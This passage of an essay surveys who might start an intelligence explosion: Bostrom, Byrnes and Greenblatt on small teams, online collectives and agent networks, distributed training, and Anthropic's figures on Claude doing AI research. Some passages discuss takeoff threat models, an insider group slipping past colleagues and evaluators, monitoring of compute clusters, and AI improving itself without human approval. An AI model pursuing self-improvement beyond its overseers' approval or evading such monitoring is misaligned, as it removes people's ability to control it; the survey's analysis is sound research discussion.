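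UberTool would also have kept Fable 5.2 to itself. Anthropic was not the only company with such an advantage, since OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a lower loss than its best public one. Kaplan's article is a leak of the kind Hanson had in mind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his company's loss curve in November, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wanted to respond by publishing Anthropic's.

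### Bostrom on the size of the project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the size of the winning project would depend on the route to superintelligence. Copying a human brain into a computer would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. Raising human intelligence with drugs, genetic changes or brain implants would take many inventions and tests, and so probably a whole industry and a national programme. Making organisations and networks more intelligent would involve much of the world economy.

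Bostrom was less sure about AI. He thought it might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. It depended on the design of the seed AI, an AI that can understand and rewrite its own program. A small team might manage it if the seed AI was a simple system that worked once somebody got a few basic principles right, but the project would have to be large if the system had many parts that people had to tune to one another and then fill with hand-made knowledge. The small team would still rely on decades of other people's work, and Bostrom thought its chances were better if most of that work was public.

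Openness helps the small team's competitors just as much, though. If published papers contain everything except the last idea, many other groups are also one idea away. The small team may well finish first, but others will soon catch up unless its idea is hard to rediscover.

Today's AI fits neither of Bostrom's descriptions well. Hanson argued in 2008 that an AI would need a huge stock of knowledge, and he defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. He was right about the quantity. But a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, learns automatically from text that millions of people wrote. One training run therefore lets a single company collect the small pieces of knowledge that Hanson expected to stay spread across the economy. The companies' own know-how about training is harder to collect, and it took many teams years to build.

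### Byrnes and the thirty person-years

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the most detailed modern defence of the old idea that a small group could start a singularity. Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make brain-like AI safe, does not expect LLMs ever to become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI that learns the way the human brain does. He guesses that it may take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the point where this AI seems irrelevant to the point where it is superintelligent. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts millions of person-years between the same two points.

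His main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

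The required computing power would also be small. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the leading LLMs of 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the human-level AI would need about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. Once the method is known, he thinks tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could use it.

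Byrnes gives a separate reason why little work would remain after the AI first looks impressive, based on how the two kinds of AI learn. An LLM imitates human writing, which makes it useful early but, he thinks, then keeps it near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI has to work everything out for itself, so it would look weak for a long time, especially next to LLMs. By the time it could do something they couldn't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that took little more.

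Byrnes also says he can't think of an obstacle that would make the takeoff gradual. It would have to allow an AI to be impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers did get stuck, he argues, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would suddenly make sense to anyone who understood the core. He estimates that the transition to superintelligence would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run.

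### Objections to a short last step

The longest reply to Byrnes came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt expects a poor version of any new method to come first, and companies to run it on enormous clusters and combine it with LLMs. He thinks somebody with far more hardware would have used the method to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developing it took many years.

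Greenblatt argued against the comparison using AlphaZero's record. He measured skill in standard deviations among human Go players and estimated that AlphaZero improved by two to four standard deviations with each tenfold increase in computation. A skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman one perhaps 7.5. He estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

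That doesn't rule out Byrnes's scenario. If one gaming card produces a skilled human, 300 cards produce a superintelligence, and a small laboratory can buy 300 cards. But Greenblatt expects a much lower return once AIs match the best humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate applied across the whole gap, the AI would need 5.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 4.6, tenfold increases, which is roughly 40,000 times the computation. The small laboratory would then need a large data centre. The answer depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured for a brain-like AI. Greenblatt could also imagine it rising to between four and six standard deviations, and the AI would then pass through the human range in months or even weeks.

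Another commenter disputed the claim that the useful parts arrive all at once, because evolution works in small steps and keeps only those that help. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so engineers who had found a few of them might have a passable AI and a lot of work left. Someone replied that copying a finished machine differs from evolving it. A modern steam engine developed from cruder engines that all worked, but if you copy its parts one by one, the copy may not run until you add the last one. Both arguments are reasonable, and the length of the last step remains uncertain.

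Even if Byrnes is right about how much work remains, a small group might not take the step alone. Fifteen people need two years to do 30 person-years of work. A company with a thousand researchers on the problem could in principle do it in 11 days, though research rarely divides up that neatly. Byrnes also thinks researchers will publish their toy models and code on the way to the new method. The small group stays ahead only if the remaining work is near the bottom of his range or if nobody else notices what the published results mean. He does expect the method to stay obscure until very late, which would help the small group.

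Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to one strict version of the scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The estimate is low partly because the conditions are narrow. They exclude a team of 50 with a thousand chips and six months, which most people would call a small laboratory. He also treats the huge investment in AI as fairly weak evidence for a slower takeoff, shifting the odds by about two to one, because people who expected a slower takeoff had reason to predict that investment, unlike people who expected a basement project.

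Events since 2025 have weakened one of Byrnes's assumptions. He expected LLMs to remain everyday aids for researchers, like code editors, and never to become autonomous researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found. Claude, an LLM, has since found a proof with Alpöge, though an enormously long one. A short proof may still exist, so the example isn't wrong. But if LLMs can do original research, they may well find the brain-like method before people do, and the companies with the most LLMs and chips would then be likely to find it first. This possibility matters a great deal for the size of the initiator, though Byrnes considered it and said he wasn't sure he cared, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

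### What a frontier model takes in 2026

Byrnes's AI is hypothetical. A small laboratory that wanted to start a takeoff with existing kinds of AI would have to build a model at least close to the best, and training one takes less computation than most outsiders had assumed. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that algorithms had contributed most to the growth in what models can do. According to 机器之心, he also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

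In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the figure as bad news for anyone hoping to control AI by monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's use of "most" was consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

A well-funded start-up could afford a run this size. A commenter on Byrnes's post put the cost of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $67 million.

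But the final training run is a small part of the expense. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training of models it released. Staff numbers are also large. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors.

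Even with better ideas, a small laboratory may still need large experiments. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements to training do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test might see a gain of 10% and drop the technique. Such improvements favour whoever has the biggest computers, even when the idea itself is simple.

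The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best evidence that a fairly small team can get close to the leading AI developers. Its December 2024 report on the V3 model lists about 200 authors and puts the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 came near the best American models of the time. But DeepSeek was catching up and could learn from what the leaders had published and sold, while an initiator has to go first.

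Investors have funded small laboratories that are trying. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 solely to build a superintelligence, raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. That would buy 15 training runs at the price above. The company had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Ricursive Intelligence aims more directly at self-improvement, with AI that designs the chips on which better AI will run. Two former Google researchers launched it in December 2025, and it raised $300 million the following month. Their best-known result, a system for laying out chips, dates from their time at Google. Investors take small laboratories seriously, but this funding isn't evidence that either company has a machine that improves itself.

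### Inventors and controllers

Bostrom separated the people who build a system from those who decide whether, how and when to build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb, but the military controlled them, the government directed the military, and the government answered to the voters.

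In frontier AI, too, far fewer people make the decisions than do the work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A few people can evidently decide when a very large project goes ahead, but that doesn't make them a small initiator, because the project still depends on the work of thousands of employees.

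The two counts could converge if AI takes over the work. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that share approached 100%, ten people with access to the company's best internal model and its data centres could do what now takes a whole research staff. That group would be as small as Yudkowsky's basement team, but it would have billions of dollars' worth of machines and would not need Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm.

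Such a group would have to get past its own colleagues, who run the machines and can see what is running on them. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the same access to its systems and data as its internal risk assessors. A group working in a basement would have no colleagues or evaluators watching it, but it would also have far fewer resources.

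## Could an online collective start it?

People outside the big companies could try to make up for their lack of computers and staff by working together over the internet. Clemmensen suggested something like this in May 1998, when he half-jokingly listed a mailing list among the possible initiators. Other writers expect the internet itself, or the chips connected to it, to become intelligent. Still others see society and its technology as one thinking system. The initiator size would be zero for a network that became intelligent unaided, perhaps a few hundred for a mailing list, and billions for society as a whole.

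Some scenarios about the internet "waking up" involve no collective. In October 1997 Clemmensen told a newcomer that someone would write the correct software, and the web would then "wake up and take over". Bostrom later thought it at least conceivable that a web-based system with plenty of computing power, lacking only one ingredient, could "blaze up with superintelligence" when that ingredient arrived. In both scenarios the network spans the world, but a lone programmer could supply the missing piece.

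### Vinge's bet on scattered machines

On 15 September 1998 Vinge ranked the possible futures for the Extropians email list as if he were betting on them, which he called "really foolish". His order, from most to least likely, was:

1. a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution"
2. no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity
3. intelligence amplification, tied with Metaman

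Metaman, Vinge's scenario of a gentle takeoff of society and its machines together, comes from Gregory Stock's 1993 book of that name. "Fine-grained" computing takes place in vast numbers of small devices instead of a few large ones. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if networks reached the chips inside ordinary objects, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

He later named this path Digital Gaia. In a 2008 version that Gizmodo summarised, the network of embedded chips becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Vinge (2010) distinguished it from "computer networks plus humanity", in which people are part of the mind. He noted that the machine side of that partnership has much more room to grow than the human side, which can never exceed a few billion people. He also counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers working on one path or another, many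 of them unaware that they were part of the enterprise. An initiator can thus be very large without anyone intending to start a singularity.

Vinge's favourite scenario in the 1998 ranking combined a distributed start with a sudden onset, which neither Clemmensen nor Sandberg had proposed. Clemmensen's spike was small and sudden, and Sandberg's swell was large and slow. On their own, those two scenarios might suggest that a widely spread start has to be slow.

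The ranking doesn't explain the suddenness, but a 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies to critics suggests how it might happen. He imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Nodes would merge to work on a very hard problem and separate again for smaller jobs. His models were bacteria, which exchange genes across a wide range of types, and companies, whose knowledge often survives when they fail. Because the hardware would already be in place, a better method found at one node could reach the others as fast as the network could carry it.

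Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, later used the distributed scenario as his example of a soft takeoff, which would last years and might leave time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds. His earlier ranking is therefore weak evidence that a distributed takeoff would be sudden, although he once found that combination the most plausible.

His second bet, that no singularity happens, also depended on whether people would learn to make enormous numbers of computing parts work together. Vinge imagined historians in 2050 explaining the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness can grow only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If E is effectiveness and H is hardware power, then E = a log₂ H, and each doubling of H adds the same amount, a. Twenty doublings make the hardware about a million times as powerful but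 add only 20a. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but in the future he imagined, every attempt to coordinate a very large distributed system ends in disaster.

Vinge said he would bet on Murphy if people continued to build software by conventional engineering, but would expect the singularity if biological terms best described the most powerful systems ten or fifteen years later. Today's LLMs fit the biological description fairly well, because developers train them instead of writing out their rules. But so far they run in huge data centres, not in the billions of household objects he described.

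### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

Two days before Vinge wrote his ranking, another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, argued that the singularity had already happened. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make both. He described the Western market as an ocean of human minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. In his account, when enough of them agree on a goal, they form a huge temporary structure, such as the war industries of the 1940s or the Moon programme. He argued that a chief executive has an ordinary mind but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing".

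Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, similarly claimed in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025).

On this account, the initiator includes nearly everyone who ever traded or wrote anything down, and the takeoff lasts for millennia. That is a defensible use of the words, but it leaves open whether something much faster is coming. Sullivan addressed this question five days after his first post. Engineers use each generation of chips to design the next, so the loop that was supposed to produce a singularity was already running. He expected it to produce exponential growth and saw no reason for that growth to be explosive.

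*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives several reasons why companies haven't undergone an intelligence takeoff. One is that only some work divides well among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but playing Go is hard to divide. In 2010, a company as large as Microsoft could have picked out its strongest Go player, but it would not have played much better than that person and would have lost to the world champion.

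One of Arbital's examples was an online collective that played a single game of chess in 1999 against Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player. More than 50,000 people voted on the collective's moves over the internet, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. The crowd gave him a hard fight, so discussion and voting probably improved its play, but not enough to beat the best individual.

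Companies face limits even on work that can be divided. A thousand employees can do more thinking than one, but none of them thinks faster, and the company can't redesign their brains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence to companies. They come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

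These objections are strong against a collective of people but weaker against a collective of programs, because somebody can rewrite a program or run it on faster hardware.

### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, has developed the most detailed theory in which society as a whole becomes the superintelligence. He defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all people and machines as they interact through the internet. He regards society as an organism made of organisms, with the global brain as its nervous system. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he traces the idea to several older traditions, whose writers compared society to a living thing, wanted a universal network of knowledge, or expected evolution to produce a higher level of mind.

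Heylighen (2013) argues in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* that the superhuman intelligence of the singularity will emerge from the network that connects people and their machines, not from a single AI system. His main reason, given in the 2012 article *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, is that intelligence depends on a rich and constant exchange with the outside world, in which one acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In his view, a program that rewrites itself inside a computer has hardly any such contact, so better code would not give it the knowledge it lacks. The network can draw on the billions of eyes and hands of the people on the internet.

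This argument works well against Clemmensen's timetable of five years' discoveries in an hour, since nobody can test a drug that fast. It is weaker against present AI, which is not isolated. LLMs learn from human writing, and they can search the internet and operate other software. An AI can have plenty of contact with the world and still belong to one company. Some fields also require little contact, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed.

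A commentator replying to Heylighen in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015) credited him with making a benevolent global brain plausible but found no strong argument that it was particularly likely. The commentator said individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant first.

One reason to take this reply seriously is that people need minutes or days to answer one another, and their institutions take years to change. Arbital contrasts an organisation, whose members have to explain things to each other in words, with an AI that could run one very large brain with fast internal connections. The global brain also lacks a single agent that could try to improve the whole. Its members change their own small parts for their own reasons, and others copy the changes that work. Economies have grown this way for centuries, but never nearly as fast as a spike.

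In IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a general AI could study the internet, become the "central conscious theater" of the global brain and give it more unified goals. This would give the online collective the agent it lacks, but the people who built the AI would have a better claim to be the initiator than the billions of people connected to it.

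### Networks of AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents that each lack general intelligence on their own. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, often with tools such as a web browser.

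In one example, a coordinating agent accepts a job to produce a financial report and asks a search agent for market news and company filings. Another agent extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and one that can run code looks for trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because frontier models cost too much for most everyday tasks. Businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, which creates a market for specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. The agents also need shared standards for finding each other and exchanging work. Some already exist, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and they may matter as much as the agents' own skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains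 expensive, but it could become complex very quickly if the cost falls almost to zero.

The onset could be slow, with skills accumulating gradually, or fast, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator (the program that divides up the work) and the whole network improved at once. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports the fast version with a mathematical model. Agents that share a task queue or a codebase interfere with each other when they all do the same thing, so they benefit from taking different roles. In the model, an operator can abruptly shift the network to coordinated work just by routing tasks and messages better. No individual agent changes, so tests of individual agents would not detect the transition. This scenario is the closest modern counterpart to Vinge's distributed hard takeoff.

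Tomašev and colleagues would look for a patchwork AGI by searching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They would still count a group that includes humans as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs.

The case for a network of agents starting the singularity first was stronger when its proponents made it. They pointed out that single agents had patchy skills, and that most models could not handle software tasks that would take a skilled person three hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The more a single model can do, the less it needs help from specialists. Specialised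 agents may remain in use because they cost less, but then the network mainly makes the work cheaper. Many teams of agents are also copies of one model, like the 60 copies of Claude, all owned by one company, that vetted ideas about the zeta function.

General ability alone would not amount to a takeoff either, since the network would also have to use it to improve its agents or how it organises them. Tomašev and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to propose automatic limits on any agent that creates new agents too fast or monopolises computing resources.

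Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the picture of one mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They believe earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as larger primate groups, language, and writing with its institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working in shifting teams with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. An agent with a hard task can already start copies of itself, give them parts of the task and combine their answers.

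Their experimental evidence comes from inside single models. They found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem in writing before answering, produce something like a debate between several points of view. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made such debate more common.

This is good evidence that debate improves reasoning, but it is odd support for a plural intelligence explosion because it shows that one model can hold the debate alone. A laboratory may be able to get the benefits of a society of thinkers without building one. An initiator of eight billion people also has the same weakness as Sullivan's market. If everybody is part of it, its size doesn't help explain why a takeoff starts when it does.

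### Training a model over the internet

An online collective could also build its own model, which is the closest thing today to Clemmensen's mailing list. The main difficulty is slow communication between machines. Developers normally train a model in one data centre because the machines exchange updates after every batch of data. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts connections inside data centres at more than 400 gigabits per second and those between scattered machines at less than 10.

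Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes. A full set of updates is then 1,600 gigabits, which takes 4 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second and 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. A volunteer with a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about four and a half hours.

The usual solution is to communicate less often. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains a method called DiLoCo, in which separate "islands" of computers each train their own copy of the model for several rounds before exchanging their changes. Simulations in the same paper suggest that splitting up the work adds very little to the total computation, except when there are many islands with restricted memory and little bandwidth. That exception describes volunteers with home computers well, so the method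 suits a company with several distant data centres much better.

Still, volunteers have trained working models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a community that completed a training run in 22 days on consumer hardware; a standard machine with eight data-centre chips would have needed more than three months. It also mentions a public run that split a model with 7.5 billion parameters among participants. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds promising results, particularly for models with a few billion parameters.

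One of the largest open training runs so far produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that its developers described in a 2026 report of the same name. Anyone could join the training over the internet, and the participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶, the level that Kaplan said most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

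Volunteers could probably find enough processors to close this gap. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computer time. At its peak it had 280,000 graphics processors and was the first pool of computers to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, with nothing wasted, 10²⁶ operations would take a little over three years. A top gaming card can now do more than 10¹⁴ of the low-precision operations used in AI per second, so 280,000 of them running at a tenth of that speed would need about 14 months. But protein simulations split into independent pieces far more easily than training does, and the leading companies would have released several better models in the meantime.

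### What a collective would need

To start a takeoff, a collective would need a model that is good at AI research and that its members can alter. They can alter models with downloadable weights, but the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models. The collective would also need enough computing power for both experiments and the final training run. Volunteers own the hardware, but nobody has yet combined enough of it to train a frontier model. The standards that let agents exchange work already exist.

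The members would also have to use each improvement to make the next one quickly. On a mailing list, they can argue for weeks about which experiment to run. Agents could make many of those decisions faster, but somebody would have to let them control other people's computers and check the work of contributors who might be careless or hostile. There is no public example of a volunteer project whose model has greatly accelerated the development of its successor.

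Even a collective that managed this would have trouble staying ahead. Hanson's UberTool had to keep its best tools private, whereas an open project publishes its methods so that strangers can join. *Unextractable Protocol Models* offers a partial remedy, a way to train and run a model without any participant holding all of its weights. This would stop a member from taking the model, but a company could still read about a better training method and try it on a much larger cluster the same week. The collective might find the idea that starts the takeoff, but most of the takeoff might then happen in companies' data centres.

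## Could an AI start it with no human part?

The classic argument that an AI could start a takeoff by itself comes from I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
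3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

Good argued that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it would be a better designer than they were, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. He thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. The first machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

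The argument works well for one step but doesn't show how large the later ones would be. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 1% better than the second, the fourth 0.1% better and so on, no machine ever gets more than about 11.2% better than the first. Good also compared his machine with individual people, while thousands of people build a modern AI. A machine could outdo each of them and still be slower than all of them together.

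Good's argument also starts only once the machine exists. He thought designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, which only people could acquire in 1965. In 1998, the Extropians debated whether a machine could get that far before a person working with a computer did.

### Two opposite bets

Clemmensen thought there was almost no chance that a pure AI would start the singularity, because he expected a person working with an AI to reach superintelligence first. AI research still had large gaps, but a person could supply the missing abilities at once, so the pair could cross the threshold before anyone had built an AI that needed no human help. Clemmensen allowed that the superintelligence might later separate from its human component. He saw no reason to assume that anyone would ever build an AI from scratch, because the first superintelligence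 would have taken over by then.

That last step depends on the takeoff rate. If the pair needs only weeks, a pure AI has no time to appear, but if the pair needs ten years, a pure AI could start later and still finish first.

On 12 September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the singularity to come from AI, because enhancing human intelligence is a slow, two-stage cycle in which technology makes people cleverer and those people then have to improve the technology. He had written guides to enhancement by neurosurgery, but the methods needed years of preparation and had to begin in infancy to be really effective. An enhanced baby would then need perhaps twenty years to become a researcher. A program that understands its own design can improve itself in a single stage.

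This argument is strong against surgery but weaker against Clemmensen's mouse and monitor, because a programmer can improve a tool in an afternoon and use it the same evening. But the human brain doesn't speed up, so Clemmensen's pair of human and computer would have to hand more and more of the thinking to the computer, until the pair was hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's AI.

### Yudkowsky's bottleneck

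In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe the growth of a seed AI (one that can rewrite its own program). Power is the computing capacity the AI runs on, and efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets from that power. Intelligence includes the ability to improve the program, so a more intelligent AI can make itself more efficient, which raises its intelligence again. Power barely changes in the short run, growing over months as chips improve, until the AI is intelligent enough to design better hardware itself.

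Yudkowsky described the loop in words, but it can be expressed with the k that he used ten years later for Engelbart's mouse. Here k is the efficiency gained per unit of intelligence, multiplied by the intelligence gained per unit of efficiency. He called the point at which k reaches one the "Transcend Point". Because k can change as the AI grows, an AI may be stuck for a long time and then begin runaway self-improvement.

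Yudkowsky expected the AI to get stuck at architecture, the overall design that determines which abilities a program has. An AI that doesn't understand its architecture can only speed up the parts it already has, so it eventually runs out of improvements to make. His precedent was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb. Its acknowledged weakness was that it could not program itself to work in new domains. An AI that did understand its architecture could give itself new abilities or design a better AI, and Yudkowsky guessed that architecture would be the last bottleneck.

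Yudkowsky expected the rise that followed to be sharp. It would begin below human level and pass that level quickly, because a program that matched people at everything would also have a computer's strengths. He imagined a Garry Kasparov who could have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second when he wondered where to put his queen. Similarly, people have a visual cortex that lets them see shapes without effort, but they have no such organ for writing code, and an AI could have one. He thought the rise would stop only once the AI was intelligent enough to build new infrastructure rapidly, for example with nanotechnology.

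Yudkowsky allowed one case in which limited hardware might keep the AI at human level for years. In this case, very efficient programming lets the AI match a person while using a tenth of the brain's computing power. If no more power is available and the AI can't program better than its creators, its intelligence may stay at that level through two or three doublings of computer power, or three to four and a half years at 18 months per doubling. He put the upper limit at ten years.

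A badly written AI may need a hundred times the brain's computing power to think at all. Once it learns to use that power as efficiently as a brain does, it needs only 1% of the machine to match its earlier intelligence, which frees the other 99%. In this model, a badly written AI can therefore take off faster than a well-written one.

The model is ingenious, but nobody could measure any of its slopes. Yudkowsky called the whole document a series of educated guesses. When Hanson asked for the argument behind explosive growth, Yudkowsky replied on 17 September 1998 that his theory had "advanced enough to disprove, but not to prove". That leaves k unknown at human level, the point More had doubted.

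The bottleneck also seems to be in the wrong place for LLMs, the kind of AI that people went on to build. Engineers understand an LLM's architecture fairly well, and the code that defines it is short. But most of the model's abilities depend on billions of parameters, which no person or model can yet edit the way a programmer edits code. To improve itself substantially, an LLM has to write better training code or training material and then use a lot of computing power to train a successor. That training brings back a second stage, which is usually quicker than raising a child but much slower than rewriting a program.

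### The people in a zero-human start

Yudkowsky predicted a singularity through AI alone, but people would still have to build that AI. In the post making the prediction, he allowed that "a few Specialists" might write the last lines of code. Five days later he told Hanson that building an AI that could design its own architecture would take a Manhattan Project. His *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of finishing such a project by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before other, more destructive technologies arrived.

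Every scenario with zero humans has a human history like this, because somebody has to build the first machine. Human involvement can only fall to zero later, when the AI carries on without its builders. A more useful question is therefore when the human contribution stops limiting progress. In July 1998, Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, already hoped that chips whose circuits evolve by trial and selection would remove the human programmer as a bottleneck.

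The limit can last long after people have handed over most of the work. Suppose they keep 5% of it and an AI does the other 95% instantly. Their 5% still takes as long as before, so the whole job can go at most 20 times as fast. If people keep 1%, the maximum is 100 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

People can hand over AI research in roughly four stages: the AI writes the code, then runs the experiments, then chooses which research to pursue, and finally works without anyone's approval. The initiator's size reaches zero only in the last stage, though people may stop slowing the research earlier if they approve everything quickly. The stages overlap in practice. Anthropic has published the most about how far it has gone in each.

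### How much Claude does at Anthropic

The first stage is nearly complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The figure was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said Claude's share is 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

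Claude is also very good at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so it doesn't mean a frontier model could be trained 52 times as fast. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is an AI speeding up parts that already exist.

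In a more open-ended experiment that was closer to real research, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings, reaching 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

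The third stage has hardly begun. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. The best model's steps were judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

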